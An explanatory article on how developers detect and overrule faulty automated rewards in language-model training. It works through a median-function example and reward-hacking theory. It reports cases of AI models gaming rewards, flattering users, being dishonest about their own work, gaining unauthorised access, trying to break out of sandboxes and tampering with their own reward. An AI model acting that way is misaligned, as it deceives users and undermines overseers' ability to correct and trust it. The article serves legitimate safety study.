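# Human override of automated reward signals in AI training

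## Automated rewards and what it means to overrule one

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers who train large language models this way leave almost all of the scoring to software, and the score it assigns is an automated reward. An override is a person's decision to replace, correct, discard or withdraw an automated reward because it is wrong.

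Developers rely on software to score outputs because training produces too many for people to read. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that each training step used 1,568 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt. Many of these roughly 25,000 outputs were long sessions of work on a code base. In this kind of training, software scores the outputs and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

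### The training loop

A model that is learning to write code might be given a prompt for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list or, if the list has an even number of entries, the average of the two middle values. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability, so sampling from it several times yields different functions. Suppose four samples produce two correct functions, one that crashes, and one that sorts the list and returns whatever is in the middle position. This last function works for every list of odd length but fails for most others. Given 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5.

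A program then runs all four functions against a set of tests. The tests happen to include only lists of odd length, so the middle-position function passes along with the two correct ones. Those three score 1 and the crashing function scores 0.

Next comes the update. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the general shape of the rule, which in the notation of prompts and outputs reads:

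Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, θ is the model's parameters, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. Ψ is a number for how good y was, and the update makes y more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

One common choice for Ψ is the output's score minus the average score of all outputs sampled for the same prompt. In the example the average is 0.75, so each passing function gets +0.25 and the crashing one gets −0.75. The update therefore reinforces the middle-position function as much as the two correct ones. The loop then repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed policy, often for thousands of rounds. In its basic form, the update uses only the score from the grading, not which tests ran, what they left out or what the developer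 intended.

### Where the scores come from

The tests in the example are a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects an output. A more familiar verifier compares a pupil's final answer to an arithmetic problem with the answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such checks. An output earns a fixed reward if the program can confirm that it is correct, and nothing otherwise.

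Many tasks, such as writing a polite email declining a wedding invitation, have no answer key, but people can tell which of two drafts they prefer. Developers can train a second model, the reward model, to predict such preferences. It gives each draft a score r. In the standard version that Lambert describes, the predicted probability that a person prefers draft 1 to draft 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means a probability of about 88 per cent. Once trained, the reward model can score drafts that no person has compared.

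A language model can also grade responses directly against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For a meeting summary, the criteria might be that it records every decision (weight 3), names a person responsible for each (weight 2) and stays under 200 words (weight 1). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ wₖ · sₖ, where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. A short summary that records all the decisions but names nobody would earn 3 + 0 + 1, or 4 points out of 6. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied such rubrics to medicine and science, where a good answer has several parts and a program can check only some of them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. A reader can see which criterion a response lost points on, but the verdict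 on that criterion still depends on a language model's judgement.

Developers mix these sources. For office tasks, Xiaomi's team used rubrics in which code checked items such as database values and file formats, and a language model judged the more open-ended items.

### Proxies and reward hacking

The developer of the coding model wants a function that computes medians, but the training loop rewards any function that passes the tests. A score that stands in for the real aim is a proxy reward, and all three kinds of grader produce one. A test suite covers only a handful of the possible inputs. A reward model generalises from a limited set of comparisons, and its predictions may fail on text unlike anything in that set. A rubric contains only what its writer thought to include.

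Better design narrows the gap but rarely closes it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else. Many of these are hard to measure, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each. They also describe how people come to adopt faulty proxies in good faith. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the aim under those conditions. In traffic control, the aim might be short commutes and the measure average speed, and higher speeds go with shorter commutes as long as people drive as usual. Training, however, searches for whatever raises the measure, including behaviour that no ordinary driver shows, and the link between speed and commuting time may not hold for that behaviour.

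Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while failing at the intended task. Laidlaw and colleagues define this precisely relative to a base policy, a reference for ordinary behaviour (for a language model, typically the model before reinforcement learning). Under their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. The first condition prevents absurd scoring rules from counting as hacked proxies, and the second excludes training that falls somewhat short of the ideal but does no worse than the base policy.

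The middle-position function does not meet that standard by itself, because it is one output and the definition concerns a whole policy. It is more narrowly an accepted error, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses R for the verifier's verdict and c for true correctness, so an accepted error is any output with R = 1 and c = 0. The paper calls each such output a "hack", but the term does not imply intent. A model that returns the middle entry may simply have misunderstood medians. The problem starts when the training update reinforces the mistake. If accepted errors multiply quickly enough, the average reward rises while the share of correct functions falls. Detecting this requires an audit, which checks the output's correctness independently of the automated reward.

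Graders also score some work too low. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes verifiers that gave a reward of 0 to correct solutions, for instance because the reference answer was wrong or because a test accepted only one implementation. A correct median function could fail because it returns 2.0 where the test expects the text "2". Overrides can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, although most published practice concerns lowering scores.

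### Three levels of override

A reviewer who reads the middle-position function and sees that it is wrong can act on the single score, the tests, or the whole task. Managers face a similar choice when they decide whether to adjust one person's bonus or rewrite the bonus formula.

**Changing one score.** The reviewer replaces the 1 with a 0, or discards the output so that the model learns nothing from it. These options have different effects on the update. She has to act after the grader scores the output and before the update uses the score. She needs only the code, a record of how the model produced it, and one input on which it fails. Her decision doesn't change the tests, so the model will get another 1 if it writes the same function again.

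At 25,000 outputs per step, developers seldom make such changes by hand. They decide in advance which outputs should lose their reward and let a second grader apply the decision. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language-model judge examined submissions that had passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero reward. Xiaomi's grader also gives zero reward to coding sessions in which it finds evidence that the model relied on a leaked or outside answer. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, the developers exclude confirmed hacks from training and can flag suspicious cases for further review.

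Software changes each score, but a person decided that the second grader's verdict should override the first, so whether these count as human overrides depends partly on which step one considers. The update is the same whoever changed the score, and to that extent findings about automatic corrections also apply to manual ones. However, the second grader is also automated and has its own blind spots. The judges in the examples look for cheating, so they might well miss an honest mistake about medians.

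To **correct the scoring function**, the reviewer, or more likely the engineer who maintains the task, adds a test that checks that the median of the list 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5. The middle-position function then fails whenever the policy produces it, without anyone having to notice it again. The equivalent for a rubric is to rewrite a criterion, and for a reward model, to retrain it on better judgements.

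Engineers can correct a faulty grading rule before or during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained to work as an organisation of several agents. Its developers audited their training environments (each a task with its files, tools and grading code) before launch and every one to three days during the run. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during that run, and confirmed every finding on the raw event logs before acting on it. This caution makes sense because a mistaken change to the tests spoils every later score, while a mistaken change to one score spoils only one data point. Engineers therefore need evidence of a fault in the rule itself, such as a mismatch between the task's requirements and the tests. One bad output may reveal the mismatch, but the engineer still has to ask what else the new test will reject. Xiaomi's reviewers tightened criteria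 that accepted incomplete work and loosened those that rejected valid solutions.

After the reward is corrected, whatever the model learned about medians from earlier updates remains in its parameters until later training changes it or the developers restore a copy saved before the fault.

**Withdrawing a signal or an environment.** The developers can also stop using the median task, or stop using one of the rewards that contribute to a total score. Whoever chooses the material for the training run makes this decision. Withdrawal makes sense when a repair would take more work than the signal is worth, or when the signal encourages something nobody wanted. The evidence may come from far outside the grading code. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced a habit of the company's models to one reward and removed that reward.

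Withdrawing the median task stops the reward for correct functions as well as for the wrong one. This hardly matters when it is one task among thousands. But if an automatic test-writer left the same gap in a whole family of tasks, withdrawing them all would give up much of what the model could have learned from them, and repair starts to look like the better option. Developers can also act at more than one level. An engineer might zero the score immediately, withdraw the task later that day, and restore it the following week with the missing test added.

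### Labelling, designing and stopping

Human judgement also enters training in ways that are easy to confuse with an override. When people compare two drafts of an email so that developers can train a reward model on their choices, they overrule nothing, because no automated score exists yet. Writing the first set of tests or the first rubric is also part of creating the scoring rule. The same comparison becomes an override if the reward model has already scored one draft far higher and the person decides that its score should not stand. The distinction is less clear when developers collect many such disagreements and retrain the reward model on them. This takes the form of preference labelling, but it belongs at the second level because its purpose is to correct a scoring function already in use.

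Overriding a reward changes what the model learns from a training run, and the run can continue without interruption. An operator who instead shuts down a deployed model or stops a task halfway changes what the system is doing now but leaves its parameters and reward unchanged. Pausing a training run freezes the parameters for a while, but if training resumes with the same tests, the middle-position function will again receive a reward of 1.

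## How developers find a faulty reward and decide to overrule it

A missing test for medians is easy to find once someone reads the incorrect function. Other reward faults first appear as a habit in a released model, months after training, and no single answer shows which reward caused the habit. Someone has to notice the habit, trace it to a reward, decide to change the reward, make the change, and check that it worked. OpenAI's account of its models' habit of mentioning goblins covers most of these steps in unusual detail.

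### Noticing the habit

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, and in November 2025 OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Words can still be rare after such increases, and staff did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

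No evaluation score or training metric had shown the problem, which was how often the word "goblin" appeared across many answers. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, so a reviewer reading answers one at a time would have had no reason to mark any of them down. Staff found the first link to a cause only after a second, larger rise in the word's use, with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

Anthropic caught a comparable habit during training. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff saw that the model Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts did mention a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes when the prompt did not. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic had been building tools to monitor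 for such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack went unnoticed until late in training.

In a much earlier case nobody was watching. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Their reward for a continuation y of a passage x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

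Here r is the score from a reward model, π is the policy, ρ is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of a penalty for diverging from ρ. The penalty keeps the text readable while training raises r.

A change to the code then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the run maximised −r while still holding the policy close to natural language. The researchers had told their labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings. With the sign reversed, those continuations received the highest rewards, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

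The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem once it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller stop a training run that had gone wrong, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the assembly line. Labellers could otherwise object only by giving low ratings, which the bug turned into higher rewards, whereas a stop signal would have bypassed the faulty code.

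### Tracing it to a reward

When OpenAI broke down the GPT-5.4 traffic, it found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select at the time. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

This suggested that the Nerdy personality was involved, but not yet that a reward was. Whenever a user selected Nerdy, the model received an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and that instruction alone might have led it to mention goblins a few times. However, mentions seemed to be increasing from one model release to the next, so staff suspected something in the training.

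Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same matters because some prompts, such as a request for a fairy tale, call for goblins anyway. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets staff audited.

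That figure counts datasets, so it shows the direction of the preference but not its size. The comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of the word from that of the style around it. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, in which case the reward was scoring the playfulness it was meant to encourage, and goblins happened to appear in the playful answers. The effect on the model is much the same either way, because the update reinforces the whole output, including the goblins. A sharper test would have been to score each answer twice, once with the creature and once with a duller word in its place, or to train a copy of the model without the reward, but OpenAI reports neither.

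OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy instruction, yet goblins also appeared in answers written without that instruction. Staff tracked both groups during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if the rate had tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the instruction, it might have risen from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from answers written with the instruction to those written without it. This seems reasonable, though another change during the same training could also have raised both rates.

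OpenAI also describes how the habit can outlast the reward. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate the text it is given. If the reward has made goblins more common, some of these examples will contain goblins, and the next model will learn from them even if developers no longer reward the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many such examples. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

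### Deciding when the metrics look good

Removing the goblin reward was probably an easy decision. No product depended on it after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and few people would have wanted more mentions of goblins. The company faced a much less clear decision in April 2025, when most of the measurements supported the wrong choice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. Among several changes, developers had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

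Adding a new reward signal can make training favour worse answers even when the old signal has no fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering answer 0.5, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Training on the primary reward alone favours the candid answer. If the developers average the two rewards, the candid answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.65, so training now favours flattery. The feedback signal is still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

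Before the launch, the company's standard evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand had doubts. They worried mainly about a change in tone and style, and some indicated that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no launch evaluation measured it. Managers had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague doubts, and they decided to launch.

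The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked because OpenAI's A/B tests draw on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the developers had just added to the reward, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the test. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence that did not come from a metric.

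OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In the later post, OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and accepts that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

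The testers were judging a finished model, not asking anyone to override a reward, and no one had yet connected their unease to the thumbs signal. Holding the launch would only have given the company time to look for the connection. The rollback replaced the model that people were using but left the training rewards as they were. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine "core training techniques", but it did not say in the longer post whether developers removed the feedback signal or gave it less weight.

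OpenAI changed its rule for launches. It committed to treating behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to blocking on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding evaluations for sycophancy.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview about the decision with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often pushed ahead without asking permission. The decision was a change from 2025, but it was easier than the one about GPT-4o because OpenAI's own alignment tests had detected the problem. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would now hold back a model on a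 tester's hunch if all its test results were good.

People can also wrongly overrule a correct automated warning. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag suspicious training environments and a person decides whether each flag is justified. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also wants the environments' owners to help make the monitors more precise, because a reviewer who sees many false alarms will become quicker to dismiss the next one.

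### Who can stop a run

These accounts usually refer to the decision-maker only as "we". OpenAI does not say who approved removing the goblin reward, and Anthropic does not identify who ordered its changes to training. Anthropic does describe a division of labour in which monitors raise flags, human reviewers rule on them, and the owners of an environment repair it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those other safety-critical industries use, although the company calls that standard aspirational.

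The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and that any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

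The automatic pause would help with the problem Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019, when everyone responsible was asleep. Unlike the Andon cord, which belonged to the people reading the outputs, the vetoes belong to a few people at the top, who will mostly see summaries. A veto also covers the whole run, so a senior manager is unlikely to use it because of a dubious reward for playfulness. The teams that built the individual rewards will presumably still make most of the decisions about them.

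OpenAI's guidelines advise those teams on the rewards themselves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists manual and automated checks of training datasets, graders that penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and a general effort to avoid rewarding hacks. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects to revise them.

### Changing the reward and dealing with what the model has learned

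GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. The company removed the reward responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. Employees noticed it immediately when they tested the model in Codex. Developers then added an instruction to Codex to avoid mentioning goblins. The instruction suppresses the behaviour wherever it is present but doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to restore the behaviour.

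Anthropic responded more drastically to Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer". It discarded three days of reinforcement learning, went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from before the habit appeared, and changed the environments before continuing. Changing the environments alone would have left the habit in the parameters. Because Anthropic detected the habit early, the rollback lost a tolerable amount of training. Discarding months of training to remove a habit of mentioning goblins would be hard to justify.

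By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Teams rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that every reward now has to meet, and asked owners to test and repair their environments. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from hackable rewards to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could enter another training run.

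One fault behind the freeze was that, as Anthropic found, some runs had accidentally exposed chains of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer, to the reward function. Developers try to keep this text away from the grader because a model rewarded for reassuring reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought for Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number in Opus 4.6. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding that earlier error. The criticism seems fair, since fixing one error did not stop another from going unnoticed for a long time.

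Developers sometimes pause training for reasons unrelated to the rewards, which is not an override. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it needed time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which models run. Some of the training environments stayed out of use until someone could review them by hand.

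### Checking that it worked

OpenAI shows that GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after March, but it attributes the fall to the retirement of the Nerdy personality. That personality produced two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have lowered the total whatever happened to the reward. GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, then mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The post diagnoses the problem convincingly but doesn't show that the fix worked. Showing that would require results from a model trained from the start without the reward and on filtered data, and the post has none.

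To find out what its own corrections had prevented, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated security tests, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

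The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that hackable rewards can cause serious harm when a model trains on enough of them. It is weaker evidence about the April freeze, because the experiment concentrated bad environments that are normally scattered through a much larger mix. Anthropic says only that it suspects its quality control prevented worse incidents. In a separate assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, so clean results after a repair are not very reassuring.

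It is even harder to credit a particular reward change when the new model differs from the old one in many ways. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists grading during reinforcement learning among the improvements behind Astra, but they also included changes to the data used in the earliest stage of training, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

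### Cases that never become public

The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Companies write postmortems about failures that people noticed, which suggests that the public record is missing the failures that went unnoticed. OpenAI's users had noticed both the flattery and the goblins. Anthropic described its February rollback six months later, in a post that responded to public incidents.

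Developers have little reason to write a post about an override that quietly worked, or one that quietly failed, for example because the removed reward had been doing something useful or because the habit came back in another form. None of these accounts describes an override that the developer later regretted, though there have probably been some. Anthropic reports the share of environments it flagged, but not how many of those flags were mistaken or how many correct ones its reviewers dismissed. The published cases are therefore good evidence of how a reward can go wrong, but they don't reliably show how often developers are right to overrule one.

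Outsiders may soon see more of how OpenAI trains its models. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, and thezvi describes the terms for one of them, the evaluation group Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with access to selected models, training data and records of training interventions, and Apollo will publish a report on the incentives that training created. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

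## Why an automated score cannot reveal its own errors

In most of the cases above, the reward scores gave little warning of a fault. Moya and colleagues show why for one common kind of reward, a verifier's pass-or-fail verdict. They prove that even a complete record of training is not enough to determine whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. That requires information about correctness from another source. Their analysis assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout training and never rejects a correct answer.

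### How acceptance can rise while correctness falls

Under these assumptions, every answer is either correct, an accepted error or rejected. The policy produces a correct answer with probability p_G and an accepted error with probability p_H, so the verifier accepts an answer with probability p = p_G + p_H. The hacked share, q = p_H / p, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. Training on the verifier's reward raises p, but the reward does not depend on how p is divided between correct answers and accepted errors.

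Suppose that of every 100 functions a model writes to compute a median, 60 pass the tests, of which 42 are correct and 18 are wrong. The pass rate, p, is then 0.60, and the share of passing functions that are wrong, q, is 0.30. After training, 80 functions pass. If 32 of them are wrong, q has risen to 0.40, but the model has improved because it now writes 48 correct functions. If 40 are wrong, q is 0.50 and the number of correct functions has fallen to 40. The average reward is 0.80 in both cases.

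Correctness equals p(1 − q), so it falls whenever

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers are accepted. At the start of the example, raising acceptance by one percentage point adds 0.7 points of correctness, and a rise of about 1.2 points in q cancels that gain.

Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, an idealisation in which the parameters move continuously, without sampling noise, in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Under gradient flow, acceptance never falls, and it rises whenever correctness is falling. A developer watching the reward would therefore see steady progress while correctness declined.

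### What makes accepted errors multiply

One force, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, comes from errors the score already accepts. These errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the update favours them more strongly when they are more common. Hack bias can be weak, but it never disfavours the errors.

The other force, correctness-to-hack leakage, depends on what the rejected answers look like. Suppose the crashing functions have many special cases, the correct functions have one short special case for lists of even length, and the middle-position function has none. Training the model away from crashes then also trains it away from special cases, which favours the middle-position function over the correct ones. If the crashing functions had no special cases either, leakage would instead favour the correct functions over this accepted error.

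The formula tracks z = log(p_H / p_G), which rises and falls with q. For each group of answers, s is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest, with N standing for rejected answers:

dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The first term in the bracket, leakage, is positive if the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is hack bias. The hacked share grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

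The researchers tested this on contextual bandits, simple problems in which the policy picks one answer from a fixed list for each prompt, so that they could compute every probability exactly. In one set of runs, p started at two-thirds, q at 0.3 and hack bias at 1.2. They varied only the rejected answers, which gave initial leakage of +1, −1 or −3. With +1, correctness began to fall almost immediately. With −1, it rose for a while and then fell, and with −3 it kept rising. Even a developer who knew the starting values of p and q could not have predicted from them whether training would help.

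### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues define the training record broadly, as every prompt, answer and verdict, the model's parameters and probabilities at each step, and anything someone could calculate from these. The record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

A training record cannot show whether a wrong answer received a passing score. For example, a developer might train a model to write a function that finds the median of a list, but test it only on lists of odd length. A function that returns the middle item of the sorted list would pass. If she only ever uses lists of odd length, every function that passes the tests is correct, but if she needs the function to work on all lists, this one is wrong. Training depends on the tests, not on how she will use the function, so given the same random choices, the model would write the same functions,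 receive the same scores and make the same updates in both cases. A monitor that reads only this record is therefore as likely to raise a false alarm in the first case as to catch the real error in the second.

Even if the monitor knows that some accepted functions are wrong, it cannot tell which ones from the training record. Some programmers want the upper median, the higher of the two middle values, which is 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. If the developer wants this, the middle-position function is right and the functions that average the two values are wrong. If the developer wants the average, the reverse is true. The training record is the same in both cases, so any label the monitor gives the middle-position function will be wrong in one of them. The general proof takes any possible assignment of right and wrong to the answers and reverses it for every accepted answer. For any given accepted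 answer, the monitor must then be wrong at least half the time under either the original assignment or the reversed one.

Moya and colleagues use "selective control" to mean that p_H falls and p_G does not. A controller that reads only the record cannot guarantee this, even though it only has to make errors rarer, not identify them. It would adjust the training in the same way under both requirements, and no adjustment can satisfy both. For example, making the middle-position function less likely would remove errors under one requirement and correct answers under the other.

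Common safeguards have the same limit. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in the GPT-2 experiment, restricts how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but not whether it rises or falls. The researchers also tried penalising the size of the reward gradient in the bandit. With no penalty, every recorded update was selective under one version of the truth and none was under its reverse. With the strongest penalty, none was selective under the first version and fewer than a quarter were under the second.

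Anyone who knows what a median is could read the prompt and see that the middle-position function is wrong. The proofs rule out only a guarantee that holds for every truth consistent with the verifier's verdicts, and a reader who understands the word "median" has already excluded most of those truths, using knowledge that the verifier did not supply. The result is close to a truism, but it rules out some tempting remedies, such as running the same tests on more answers or looking for a cleverer statistic in the reward curve. A sudden jump in reward is a good reason to read the outputs, but whether to overrule the reward depends on what the reader finds there.

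### Using audits to correct the update

Moya and colleagues propose a method, projected audit correction, that adds outside information to the update. A person or program audits a sample of accepted answers. The developers use the errors found to estimate h, the direction in parameter space that would raise the probability of accepted errors fastest. If the audit covers a random quarter of accepted answers, they give each error four times the weight so that the estimate is correct on average.

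The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of h from the ordinary update. However, the middle-position function shares most of its code with the correct functions, so making it less likely may make them less likely too. In a bandit with a neural-network policy, this correction initially reduced both accepted errors and correct answers.

The projection is meant to prevent that. If g is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, the method removes the part of h that lies along g:

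h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

The corrected update is g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is perpendicular to g, subtracting it does not change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Acceptance is the sum of correct answers and accepted errors, so if the correction slows the growth of one, it speeds up the growth of the other by the same amount.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). Without a correction, acceptance grows at a rate of 1, with accepted errors growing at 0.6 and correct answers at 0.4. Removing the part of h along g leaves (0, 0.8). If λ is 1, the update becomes (1, −0.8), and accepted errors change at 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04. Acceptance still grows at 1, so correct answers grow at 1.04. If λ is 0.5, accepted errors keep growing, at 0.28.

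In general, accepted errors fall and correct answers rise if λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than g · h. The theorem requires the probabilities to change smoothly, both kinds of accepted answer to remain possible, and the audits to cover every accepted error the model might produce. If the correction also stays strong enough relative to q throughout training, with a constant κ measuring that strength, then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

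Here D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's reward pushes towards errors. The effect of the initial hacked share fades, but continuing pressure can make some errors persist. For instance, with D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the bound settles at 5 per cent.

Partial audits can also work if pushing against the audited errors also pushes against the others. The theorem does not cover kinds of error that the auditors never sample. The method also fails if h points exactly along g, because the projection then removes all of it.

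### A test on a small language model

The researchers then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on a puzzle. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the hint.

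The model first learned from a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. It then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 16 answers in each, and the researchers repeated the run with five random seeds. The table gives average results on test prompts, as percentages of all answers.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
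| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Raw correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Raw correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

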